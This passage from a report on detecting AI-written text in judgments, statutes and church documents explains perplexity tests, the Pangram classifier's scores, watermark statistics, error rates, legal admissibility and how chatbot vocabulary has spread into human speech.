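These tests need no labelled examples, but they work best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. Outsiders often can't get those for commercial models and have to use a smaller model as a stand-in. Emi and Spero point out that tests based on perplexity also fail on human documents that were in an LLM's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence, because the model has learned to predict their wording. A constitution, a much-quoted precedent or a passage of scripture will look predictable for the same reason. Researchers still use these tests, often as a baseline for newer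 detectors, but most findings about institutions come from trained classifiers.

### How Pangram learns

A trained classifier is a neural network that has learned from labelled examples to tell the labels apart. Pangram, made by the Brooklyn company Pangram Labs, is the classifier that researchers and journalists have used most on official documents.

For the 2024 version, Emi and Spero gathered about 28 million human-written texts, none later than 2021. They paired human texts with "synthetic mirrors", AI texts on the same topic and of about the same length. To mirror a restaurant review, for example, they would ask an LLM to review the same restaurant with the same number of stars. Without this pairing, the network might learn that AI texts are longer or favour certain subjects. They also removed giveaway phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay".

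The network learns little from most of these pairs because they are too easy to classify. Emi and Spero trained it on a fraction of the collection, ran it on the remaining human texts and picked out texts that it wrongly flagged as AI. They added these to the training set with a new mirror for each, retrained the network, and repeated the cycle until the network stopped improving. This targets false positives on the kinds of writing in the collection. More than half of the collection was reviews, followed by books and scientific papers. It had no category for judgments, legislation or church documents, so Pangram's error rates on those need separate tests.

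The 2024 version had only two labels, human and AI. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, explain why two are too few. If a clerk writes one paragraph and an LLM the next, each sentence has an author and a detector can look for the boundary. If the LLM paraphrases the clerk's paragraph, every sentence is a joint product. They therefore trained a network to estimate how much an LLM had changed a text. They had LLMs edit human texts according to 303 different instructions, ranging from fixing mistakes to substantial rewriting, and measured the distance $\Delta$ (unrelated to Burrows's) between each original $X$ and its edited version $Y$. The network then had to predict that distance from the edited version alone. The best possible prediction is an average:

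$$f^*(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(X,Y)\mid Y=y\big].$$

The score is thus the amount of editing typical of texts that look like this one. If a clerk's own prose reads like polished LLM text, it gets the same score as prose that an LLM polished, because the network never receives the earlier draft.

### What Pangram's percentages mean

Pangram 3.0, released in December 2025, introduced four labels: fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. It breaks a long document into segments and labels each "within the context of the longer document" (Pangram, 2025). The documentation for version 3.1 gives a resolution of about 75 words, so a shorter human passage surrounded by AI text may get the wrong label.

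*Pangram 3.0 API Migration Guide* (Spero, 2026) describes three percentages, which are the shares of a document that Pangram labels human, AI-assisted and AI-generated. If Pangram reports that a 2,000-word judgment is 10% AI-generated, it has put that label on roughly 200 words. This doesn't mean there is a 10% chance that the judge used AI, or that an LLM supplied a tenth of the reasoning. Pangram gives its confidence separately. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer complains that many people read "100% AI" as 100% confidence.

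Each segment also has a score that is easy to misread. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4*, which quotes the maker's documentation, the formula is

$$\text{score}=P(\text{AI-generated})+0.5\times P(\text{AI-assisted}).$$

A segment can score 0.5 because the network assigns all the probability to "AI-assisted", or because it splits the probability evenly between "human" and "AI-generated". The difference matters greatly to a judge accused of using AI.

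Researchers sometimes calculate their own percentages from the labels. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) counts every segment that Pangram doesn't label human-written as AI. Suppose a ministry's report has 20 equal segments, and Pangram labels one AI-generated, four lightly AI-assisted and the rest human. The report is 25% AI by that count, while Pangram's own figure for AI-generated text is 5%. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which percentage each uses.

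Pangram takes context into account, so its label for a sentence can depend on the sentences around it. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes trials with version 4.1 in which sentences changed category when only the surrounding text changed. Pangram also rated a 2024 article as 93% human, although many of its passages were credited to ChatGPT. The trials are too small to give an error rate, and the article mixed those passages with other material. But official documents are often mixed in this way. A judgment may contain a lawyer's filing, a statute and the judge's own analysis, and testing the analysis alone could give a different result from testing the whole judgment.

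A single percentage also doesn't show how the editing is distributed. *MixDetect* (2026) scores individual words, measures the scope and intensity of AI editing separately, and multiplies them to get an overall amount. Heavy rewriting of a fifth of a judgment ($0.2\times0.8$) and light polishing of four fifths ($0.8\times0.2$) both come to 0.16. If the rewritten fifth is the legal test that lower courts must apply, the heavy rewriting is much more worrying than the light polishing.

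None of these scores comes with an explanation. A researcher can trace a Delta score back to particular words, but has no comparable way to trace a score from a large neural network. This is one argument for the simpler linear classifiers that some researchers use on parliamentary texts.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that an AI provider adds on purpose while the model is writing. In the best-known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the software divides the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens before choosing each token, and makes the green ones slightly more likely. The division depends on the preceding token and can depend on a secret key, so readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can reconstruct it and count the green tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green each time, and $g$ of a text's $n$ tokens turn out to be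 green, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{g-\gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

If half the vocabulary is green, a person writing a 200-token passage would use about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 gives a $z$ of 5.7, which would happen by chance far less than once in a million passages.

If a clerk rewrites half of the passage, the untouched half still has about 70 green tokens, but the new half has only about 50, for a total of 120. That gives a $z$ of 2.8, which about three human passages in 1,000 would reach or exceed. In practice $z$ would fall further, because replacing one token also changes the division for the next.

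The test suits official texts because it doesn't depend on style. A judge who writes formulaic English is no more likely to use green tokens than a novelist is, provided the tester counts repeated phrases only once. But the provider has to insert the watermark during generation, as Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya note. Emi and Spero observed in 2024 that LLMs without watermarks were already freely available and that a second model could remove a watermark by paraphrasing the text. Translation replaces every token, so a watermark in an Italian draft probably wouldn't survive in the English version. Set legal formulas also leave the model little freedom to choose green tokens. So although a positive result can be strong evidence that the drafter used AI, a negative one is almost no evidence against it.

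### Naming the model

A watermark could also identify the provider, if each provider used its own key. Without a watermark, identifying the model is harder than detecting AI use, because it relies on differences between LLMs, which are less stable than the habits most LLMs share. In the data of Shan and colleagues, vocabulary variety and evenness of word use were informative for nearly every model and type of text, but the usefulness of most other features depended heavily on the model and the type of text. A habit that identifies a model in Reddit posts may therefore be absent when the same model drafts a judgment.

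The candidates also keep changing because companies update their models, users give them different instructions, and drafters edit the output or pass it through a second assistant. As with Delta, a classifier that must choose from a fixed list will pick the closest model on it, even if the drafter used one that isn't listed.

Attributing a text to a particular model can work under favourable conditions. Mikros describes a classifier that distinguished closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with over 97% accuracy, but the texts were computer programs and the classifier's developers knew which models had written them. In another study that Mikros reviews, covering 18 languages, attribution got worse when researchers moved between language families and scripts. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya found that related models clustered together, but only after they pooled all the texts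 from each model. Someone with one edited judgment and no drafting records has much less information, and would need other evidence to claim that a particular company's model wrote it.

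## How reliable detection is on institutional prose

Several independent groups tested commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026, and the best detector very rarely mistook human writing for AI writing. None of the groups tested judgments, statutes or church documents, so that detector's low error rates may not hold for official texts.

### What independent testers found

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and on AI counterparts of similar content and length. Four LLMs each wrote a counterpart to every human passage. Half of the human passages came from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and Amazon and restaurant reviews. With the cut-off score at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the LLM. GPTZero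 flagged 0.7% of the human passages. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, flagged only 0.1% but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. An older open-source classifier flagged 95% of the human passages.

Researchers at the Istituto di Scienza e Tecnologie dell'Informazione in Pisa ran a harder test in Italian (Puccetti, Pedrotti and Esuli, 2026, *DeSegMa-IT at EVALITA 2026*). They gave competing teams 13,268 articles, about half from two Italian newspapers and half written by LLMs from the same papers' headlines. They discarded AI articles whose predictability was far from the human average, so that detectors couldn't rely on that clue. Pangram, which took part outside the competition and without the other teams' training articles, caught 77.9% of the AI articles and flagged no human ones. The competing teams caught 84.7% to 90.3% of the AI articles, but each also flagged between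 0.3% and 1.8% of the human ones. Most systems easily recognised Italian by LLMs that had learned mainly from English, but caught only about half of the articles by a model trained on Italian from the start.

The research group Epoch AI tested the detectors available in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Pangram also detected all 297 AI passages generated from a basic prompt of a few words. But when an LLM was given five passages by an author and imitated the style, Pangram missed 10% of the results, and 25% of those in scientific prose. A clerk who gives an assistant a judge's earlier opinions to match the judge's style is doing much the same thing, without trying to hide anything.

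The closest anyone came to official prose was a study of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026, including pages on US government sites. They treated every flag on a page from before 2022 as false. Their main detector was an open model that Pangram Labs had released, and they set its threshold so that it would flag 1% of the human texts in a standard collection. On the old English web pages it flagged 4.5%. The commercial Pangram 4 did far better, flagging 2 of 20,100 old pages, almost exactly the 1 in 10,000 that the company advertises. (Pangram supplied free credits for the study but had no say in it.)

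If a detector makes no errors on $n$ independent texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. The table applies this limit to Pangram's results. For the web pages, where Pangram made two errors, the limit is about $6.3/n$ instead.

| Test | Human texts | Kind of writing | False flags | Rate could be as high as | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
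| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | novels, news, blogs, résumés, reviews | 0 | 1 in 660 | 1.3–2.7% |
| Puccetti and colleagues | about 6,600 | Italian news | 0 | 1 in 2,200 | 22% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | blogs, fiction, science | 0 | 1 in 165 | 0% (basic prompt), 10% (imitation) |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 | web pages | 2 | 1 in 3,200 | about 13% (mostly 2023 models) |

Even these limits are optimistic, because passages by the same author or from the same site aren't independent. The random sample of 20,100 pages also probably contained only about 200 from government sites. If none of those were falsely flagged, the false-flag rate for government pages could still be as high as 1.5%.

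A detector trained on one kind of writing can fail on another. *StylOch at PAN* (Ochab, Matias and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of an experimental stylometric detector that was trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, then tested on reviews and news. It scored 0.54 on a combined measure of precision and sensitivity that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.81 for the best system. A detector trained on reviews could presumably fail on statutes in the same way. In response to the low score, the researchers trained a new version on over 500,000 texts of many kinds. In a 2025 competition that included disguised AI texts, it still flagged 13.1% of human texts as AI-written, compared with 9.4% for the best entry.

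### From error rates to false flags

The harm from a given false positive rate depends on how common AI use is. Suppose a ministry has published 1,000 documents and drafters used AI for 50 of them. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% flags 40 of those. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9.5 of the 950 human-written documents on average, so about one flag in five is wrong. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of false flags is 0.1. *Pangram is good* (Wheeler, 2026) measured Pangram's rate at 1 in 800 on one sample, which would give 1.2 false flags here.

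People often confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flag is wrong. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger veryfineprint takes the advertised rate to mean that text labelled AI has "only a one in ten thousand chance" of being human. In the ministry example, about 1 flag in 420 from a detector with that rate would be wrong. The proportion of wrong flags would be higher if AI use were rarer, and in an institution where nobody used AI, every flag would be wrong. If drafters had used AI for half of the documents, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would give 400 true flags and 5 false ones.

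### Testing one text paragraph by paragraph

Someone who tests a long document in pieces gives the detector many chances to make a mistake. Take a text of 240 paragraphs, all written by people. If the false positive rate is $\alpha$ per paragraph and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^{240}.$$

The probability of at least one false flag is about 91% when $\alpha$ is 1%, and 2.4% when $\alpha$ is 1 in 10,000. At 1%, the detector would flag 2.4 paragraphs on average in a text that no LLM had touched, so a report of two AI-written paragraphs is what we would expect by chance. Seven or more flags would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

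The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. The same few people usually wrote all the paragraphs in the same register, and one translator may have worked on all of them, so whatever made one paragraph look like AI text may be present in the next. Pangram's label for a paragraph can also depend on the surrounding text. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives on old web pages clustered within sites.

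In the extreme case where the detector wrongly flags every paragraph by 1 author in 100 and none by the other 99, its false positive rate per paragraph is still 1%. The chance of any false flag in a 240-paragraph document by one author is also 1%, rather than the 91% expected if errors were independent, but when it happens, all 240 paragraphs are flagged. Many flagged paragraphs in one document are therefore weaker evidence than the independent calculation suggests, because they may all result from the same error.

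### Correcting a raw flag rate

When the aim is to measure prevalence, researchers can subtract the expected errors. Let $f$ be the share of documents flagged, $s$ the sensitivity, $\alpha$ the false positive rate and $\beta$ the prevalence. Flags come from AI-assisted documents that the detector catches and from human ones that it gets wrong, so $f=\beta s+(1-\beta)\alpha$. Solving for $\beta$ gives

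$$\beta=\frac{f-\alpha}{s-\alpha}.$$

In the ministry example with a 1% false positive rate, the detector flags 4.95% of documents. The Rogan–Gladen correction, $(0.0495-0.01)/(0.80-0.01)$, recovers the true 5%.

The formula's estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 72% and flags 8% of a court's judgments from 2026. If its false positive rate on that court's prose is 1%, the estimated prevalence is 9.9%. If the rate is 4.5%, the estimate falls to 5.2%, and if it is 8%, the flags provide no evidence of AI use. A researcher who uses a false positive rate measured on novels could misestimate prevalence by a factor of two without knowing it.

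A court with a long archive can measure a detector's false positive rate on its own old judgments, since any flag on a judgment from 2019 is almost certainly false. Visokay and colleagues did this for web pages, measuring the rate separately by language, length and type of site. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires documents that clerks are known to have drafted with an assistant, and courts don't publish a list of those.

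### Where official texts cause errors

Set formulas make official prose predictable, which should cause the most trouble for detectors that measure predictability. Web data fit this expectation for Binoculars, a detector of that kind, which flagged 4.7% of old English-language pages on .gov sites and 3.0% of such pages overall. The open Pangram model, a trained classifier, flagged 3.4% on .gov sites and 4.5% overall, so a trained classifier doesn't necessarily do worse on government text. But .gov sites contain visitor information and news items as well as regulations, and nobody has published the same comparison for regulations alone. Visokay and colleagues suspect that page templates cause many of the open model's false flags. Courts and ministries use templates too, so the same mistake could recur in hundreds of documents.

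Quotations cause two problems. Old and famous passages can look machine-made, and veryfineprint mentions that ZeroGPT, another detector, once flagged the Texas Declaration of Independence. A judge may also quote a lawyer's AI-written filing, and a reader may then wrongly attribute the AI text to the judge. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, the model card for Pangram 4.1 (the maker's description of its proper use) puts reference sections out of scope and warns about errors in text extracted from PDFs. Both limits matter for judgments, which many courts publish as PDFs full of citations.

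AI software that converts scanned pages into text can insert material that was not in the original. When veryfineprint scanned 45 old books, the conversion software invented whole tables on blank pages. Pangram flagged four segments, and all four contained the invented material. An archive that digitises old judgments with such software could end up with AI text in a ruling from 1985.

The same model card lists AI translations as out of scope, so the published error rates don't cover them. Readers therefore can't be confident in any score for a document that may have been machine-translated, which includes many texts from the Vatican, the European Union and bilingual courts. For documents that people drafted in languages other than English, the evidence points more to missed AI use than to false accusations. In a collection covering eight such languages, Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI texts and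 the open model caught 36%. LLMs from about 2023 generated those texts, so the detection rates for current models could be higher or lower.

Mikros reports that current detection techniques have high false positive rates for non-native writers of English. One likely reason is that writers with smaller vocabularies choose more predictable words. This matters for international institutions, where many officials who draft in English are not native speakers. The low false positive rates in the table may not apply to them, since none of those tests gave separate rates for native and non-native writers.

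Mixed drafting is probably the most common case and the hardest to score. Visokay and colleagues ran three detectors on 258 English essays and scientific texts that people had written together with an LLM. The LLM's share of the words was known for each text. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of the texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. The Pangram models also flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which the LLM had supplied under a quarter of the words. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on what the reader wanted to know. The Decoder reported when Pangram 3.0 came out that Pangram has no precise boundary between "light" and "moderate" assistance. Pangram's free service showed lightly assisted text as "Human" and moderately assisted text as "AI-generated", so two journalists checking near-identical speeches could have reported opposite results.

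Old texts are convenient controls, but the detector may have seen them in training. When Pangram flagged the winner of a 2026 Commonwealth literary prize and not the earlier winners, an online commenter objected that Pangram had almost certainly trained on the earlier ones. The objection is stronger for papal encyclicals and Supreme Court opinions, which are widely available online. The scanned books tested it directly, because none of them had an ebook on Amazon or a copy on the Internet Archive. Pangram flagged no human prose in 8,029 segments, which averaged 359 words. This is good evidence against simple memorisation, at least for popular books.

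Overlap between a detector's training data and the test data can also inflate its measured sensitivity. The open Pangram model was trained on part of one of the test collections. When Visokay and colleagues excluded that collection, the model's measured sensitivity to English AI text fell from 90% to 72.5%. If they had used the 90% figure in the correction formula, they would have underestimated prevalence by about a fifth.

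Short passages contain less evidence for a detector to use. For passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram flagged up to 2.5% of human texts, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. They chose the cut-offs for each genre using the same passages they tested, so the true error rates are, if anything, higher. Binoculars flagged 6.9% of old web pages with fewer than 900 characters and 1.3% of those with 1,800 or more. Many numbered paragraphs in judgments and statutes are shorter than 50 words, so testing them one by one increases both the error rate and the number of chances for error.

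Deliberate rewording to avoid detection also lowers sensitivity, by an amount that differs greatly between detectors.

### Will detection stop working as models improve?

LLMs learn by predicting human text, so better ones might be expected to write more as people do. In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues turned this thought into a mathematical limit. Any yes-or-no detector amounts to a set of texts that it will flag. Its sensitivity $s$ is the probability that an AI text falls in that set, and its false positive rate $\alpha$ is the probability that a human text does. Let $\text{TV}$, the total variation distance, be the largest difference between those two probabilities for any possible set. Then, however clever the detector,

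$$s-\alpha\le \text{TV}.$$

If the total variation distance ($\text{TV}$) between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can't catch more than 11% of AI texts. If models improve until $\text{TV}$ is zero, no detector can do better than chance.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in the same year that $\text{TV}$ grows with the amount of text. If a feature appears in 50% of human sentences and 60% of AI sentences, and nothing else distinguishes the two, $\text{TV}$ for a single sentence is 0.1, and detection is barely better than guessing. But in 240 independent sentences, a person would use the feature about 120 times and an LLM about 144 times. A detector that counts it can catch over three quarters of AI texts while flagging about 1% of human ones. With 1,000 sentences, it catches nearly all of them. Given enough text, a detector can pick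 up any nonzero difference per sentence.

Both results are correct, and the dispute is about which situation is realistic. The reply's result holds only if the sentences are close to independent, the detector knows which feature to count, and the stretch of AI text is long. Adding 200 human-written paragraphs to one AI paragraph doesn't make the AI paragraph any easier to find. The reply is therefore more relevant to a whole AI-written judgment that a clerk approved without reading, while the limit is more relevant to two sentences in a regulation that were polished by AI.

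Detection has so far kept working as models have improved. Pangram caught every plainly prompted passage from three leading models in Epoch AI's test, which suggests that their default style was still very different from human writing in mid-2026. It was less reliable on imitated scientific prose, where it missed 16 of the 33 passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. How much AI text differs from human text depends on what the user asks for as well as on how good the model is, and the differences may be smaller in formal prose.

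### Detector scores as legal evidence

Prosecutors in the United States have already used Pangram against defence lawyers, so it matters whether courts would accept its results as evidence. Mikros describes the standard that federal courts there apply to expert testimony, which comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and was extended by *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999). The trial judge decides whether the testimony has a sufficiently reliable foundation. The judge can consider whether the technique is testable, whether experts have reviewed and published work on it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and how widely the relevant scientific community accepts it.

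Detectors do fairly well on the first two factors, since outsiders can test them and have published the results. The error rate is harder to establish. A party could cite 1 in 10,000 for web pages, but an opponent would ask for the rate on legal briefs by lawyers whose first language is Spanish, and no published test in this section gives it. Standards are also weak because companies can update a detector without notice, as Epoch AI points out, so an expert may not be able to reproduce a score from six months earlier.

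An older kind of language evidence was easier to check. Mikros recalls that twelve expressions, among them "at any rate" and "presumably", linked the Unabomber's manifesto to the writings of Ted Kaczynski. Anyone could look up those expressions in both sets of documents and argue about how unusual they were. A lawyer can't challenge a neural network's score in that way. Mikros argues that the field needs methods whose results can be explained and tests that measure error and bias across different groups of writers, but he doesn't conclude that courts should exclude all such evidence.

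### What a credible finding about one document would need

An investigator who suspects AI use in a particular judgment or encyclical should start with a clean file of the text in the language it was drafted in, and remove quotations, citations and template wording. The investigator should choose the detector, its version, the passage size and the threshold before seeing any scores. Otherwise it is easy to keep trying different ways of dividing the text until one gives a striking score.

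The controls matter more than the score, and should be human-written documents from the same institution, of the same type, length and language, and preferably by writers with similar backgrounds. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that the false positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 controls with none flagged as AI, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. A large court system can supply that many documents, but the papacy can't. Some controls should be texts that the detector can't have been trained on, such as unpublished drafts or recent documents whose human authorship is on record.

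A second detector helps if it works differently from the first. On the old English web pages, the open Pangram model and Binoculars made their mistakes almost independently. The open Pangram model flagged about 10% of pages and Binoculars about 3%, but both flagged the same page in only 0.3% of cases. (The 10% includes bilingual pages, on which the open Pangram model did very badly.) However, requiring both to flag a text caught only a third of the texts that people had written with an LLM. Two detectors from the same company are much less useful as a check. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their main calculation because it tended to miss the same AI texts as the open model.

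Even a result that passes all these checks shows only that the wording resembles AI text more than the institution's earlier prose does. It can't show whether the drafter, a translator or a copy editor used the assistant. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The writer denied using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case. To settle such a dispute, investigators need evidence beyond the finished text, such as dated drafts, edit histories, chat logs or testimony from the drafters.

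## How human vocabulary has changed since chatbots arrived

The marker method relies on a forecast from texts that predate ChatGPT. The forecast fails if people's own word choices have since changed through exposure to LLM text, a form of lexical drift (change in word use over time). A clerk who has read hundreds of chatbot answers may write "underscores" unaided, and a researcher counting words would take it for a sign of AI assistance. A detector calibrated on a court's old judgments could make the same mistake.

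Written text is poor evidence of changes in human vocabulary, because nobody can tell whether the writer chose a word or pasted it from a chatbot. Speech is better evidence, as long as the speakers aren't reading aloud. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared over 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from machine-learning conferences, and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both abstracts and talks. But researchers often prepare their talks in writing, possibly with a chatbot's help.

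### Words in unscripted speech

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, looked for the same words in podcasts, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They began with 1.4 million English-language episodes from 2017 onwards and kept the 824,634 in which at least two people took turns to speak and which a classifier labelled as spontaneous speech. The classifier was about 90% accurate and was trained on ratings that relied on hesitations, repetitions and similar signs.

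To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers had GPT models polish human texts and scored each word by how much more often it appeared afterwards. "Delve" scored highest. For each word, they then built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other words whose popularity had followed the same course in the six years before ChatGPT. They used only comparison words that GPT models neither favoured nor avoided, and left out close synonyms, since people might use "explore" less as they used "delve" more. The control estimates how the word's popularity would have changed if ChatGPT had never appeared.

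In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above its control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval of 22 to 63%. None of the 100 comparison words tested the same way diverged as sharply from its control. "Delve" was also up by about 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, though the education result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It rose by only 9% in a general sample and fell by 7% in sports podcasts. Speakers in technical fields probably used ChatGPT earlier and more, so this is roughly the pattern to expect if ChatGPT caused the rise.

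Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 rose relative to their controls after ChatGPT's release and 8 fell. The median word peaked about 50% above its control, but measuring at the peak shows the effect at its largest. The average change in trend was about 7% a year. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no change in trend at those dates.

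*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), from Florida State University, is the nearest thing to an independent replication. It analyses 22.1 million words from 17 conversational science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes of each from before and after 2022. Of 34 words that earlier work had linked to LLMs, 20 occurred in the podcasts. As a group, these became about 23% more frequent, while 87 synonyms became about 3% more frequent, a rise that chance could explain.

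The results for single words are much less consistent. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "crucial" fell by 25% and "realm" by 18%, and "surpass" rose only from about 15 uses to about 41. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the figure from Yakura and colleagues, but it was used so rarely that the rise wasn't statistically significant. "Align" also rose, perhaps because guests were talking about aligning AI with human values. Lex Fridman's long interviews supplied 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so some of the change may come from him and his guests.

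Both studies therefore point to a modest rise among people who talk about science and technology in English. The studies may include some of the same episodes, and neither covers judges or civil servants. Anderson and colleagues suggest that rural sermons would probably show no change.

Podcasts don't show where a speaker picked up a word, so Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people. Each played a game in which a chatbot described a picture and the player had to pick it out from six. The chatbot always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", and the researchers chose which one at random. When players then described the picture aloud, they used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% if the chatbot had used its synonym. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures for an imagined human partner, and the figures were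 58% and 23%. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Talking to a chatbot can thus change which words people use without their noticing, though people pick up words from one another to a similar degree. The experiment lasted only one session, so it can't show whether anyone still said "mug" a week later. It also can't show whether people adopt formal words like "meticulous" as easily.

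### Why models favour particular words

LLMs learn from human writing, yet they use some words far more than people do. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward consider several possible causes, including the algorithm, the settings that control how the model picks each word, an association between "delve" and scientific writing in particular, and human feedback. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer typically asks people to compare answers, then trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If raters even slightly prefer answers containing "intricate", this training can make the model overuse the word.

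Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, imitated this procedure and found that participants tended to prefer versions of a text containing certain words that language models overuse. This makes human feedback a likely contributor to the overuse, but the study can't show how much it contributes, because developers keep most of their rating data secret. The raters may also have different tastes from the people who later use the model, in which case the model has learned a real human preference that its users don't share.

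Chatbots' overuse of certain words also varies from one model to the next. Yakura and colleagues had successive GPT models edit scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing by about 380, GPT-4 Turbo by 100 and GPT-4o by 40. GPT-5 multiplied them by 0.7, making the word less likely than in the human originals, and it no longer overused most of the other well-known markers of AI writing. A researcher who counted "delve" would therefore miss GPT-5's editing.

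### Avoiding the known markers

People have also started to avoid the words best known as signs of chatbot writing. Geng and Trotta's *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) finds the same shift that Gray noticed in spring 2024. In arXiv abstracts, "delve" and "intricate" declined from then on, while "significant" and "additionally", which are probably too ordinary to arouse suspicion, kept rising. Anderson and colleagues report that "delve" fell in PubMed abstracts from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025.

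When a word becomes less common in written text, authors may be editing it out of LLM drafts, newer models may be using it less, or people may be avoiding it in their own sentences. Podcasts help separate these explanations because nobody edits a conversation word by word. The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then dropped below its control, by 15% in science and technology and by 35% in the general sample. Newer models don't easily explain the decline, because GPT-4o, which was released at about that time, still heavily overused the word. It seems more likely that speakers were avoiding "delve", perhaps because it had become a joke about ChatGPT. Some other words favoured by LLMs have also fallen back towards their controls, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above theirs.

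Avoiding words associated with chatbots lowers estimates of AI use in two ways. When an author deletes "delve" from an LLM's draft, the text is still AI-assisted but harder to detect. When people avoid the word in their own writing, its true rate in human text falls below the forecast, which hides some of the surplus that comes from LLMs. Researchers have begun to study constructions as well as single words, though people can avoid a construction too once enough of them recognise it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tracks the rise of antithesis, the "not this but that" pattern, in papers on language processing.

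### Native and non-native writers

Holzwarth and colleagues found that the gap in the use of marker words between biomedical papers from English-speaking countries and those from elsewhere had almost closed by 2025. They attribute the convergence to LLMs, and the timing supports that explanation.

Papers from Seoul or Milan would converge in the same way if researchers there wrote exactly as before and had an assistant polish the result, so the convergence doesn't show that they have learned to write differently. The comparison also classifies papers by the first author's country, so it counts a Korean researcher at a British university as British. As a result, in texts from institutions such as international courts, a drafter's first language may no longer be visible in the vocabulary, which makes it harder to choose matching controls for a detector.

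### What drift does to an estimate

For the word "these", an observed rate of 0.50 and a forecast of 0.33 gave a minimum of 25% AI-assisted abstracts. Suppose that people had also started to write "these" more often by themselves, and that the true human rate was 0.38. Then

$$\beta \ge \frac{0.50-0.38}{1-0.38}=\frac{0.12}{0.62}\approx 0.19.$$

If people's own use of the word rose by five percentage points, the minimum falls from 25% to 19%. The 25% minimum would be too low if people had been avoiding the word.

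| True human rate of "these" | Minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts |
|---|---|
| 0.28 | 31% |
| 0.33 (forecast) | 25% |
| 0.38 | 19% |
| 0.43 | 12% |
| 0.50 | 0% |

In podcasts, the words that LLMs favour most grew by an average of 7% a year, so a rise from 0.33 to 0.38, or about 15%, would take about two years. The example is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured the drift of "these". Yakura and colleagues removed very common words before their analysis, and a word that LLMs favour only mildly has probably drifted less than "boast".

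Rare markers are much safer than common ones. If human authors had increased their use of "delves" by 44%, as podcast speakers did, the word would still have been about 19 times as common as expected in the PubMed abstracts of 2024, instead of 28 times. For "these" the ratio is only 1.5, so a 50% rise in human use would explain the whole excess. However, rare words on their own give weak bounds.

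Drift in human vocabulary matters most when nearly every human text already contains a marker word, as tends to happen in formal English. Suppose 90% of a court's judgments were forecast to contain at least one marker word without AI, and 97% do. The estimated share of AI use is $0.07/0.10$, or 70%. If the human rate has actually risen to 93%, the estimate falls by 13 points to $0.04/0.07$, or 57%.

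Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear whether people copy chatbots' words more than they avoid them, but believe that both effects are smaller and slower than that of direct editing. The large gap between writing and speech supports this for words like "delve". They also note that surveys of researchers broadly agree with their estimates, a check that will become more important each year as the pre-ChatGPT baseline gets older.

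### Copying, learning and older trends

A marker can become more common in a court's judgments for at least three reasons. Clerks may be pasting in LLM text, they may have learned the word from LLM text and now use it unaided, or its use may have been rising anyway. All three can be true at once. LLM text may speed the spread of a word that was already becoming fashionable, and a clerk who never uses a chatbot may learn the word from a colleague who does.

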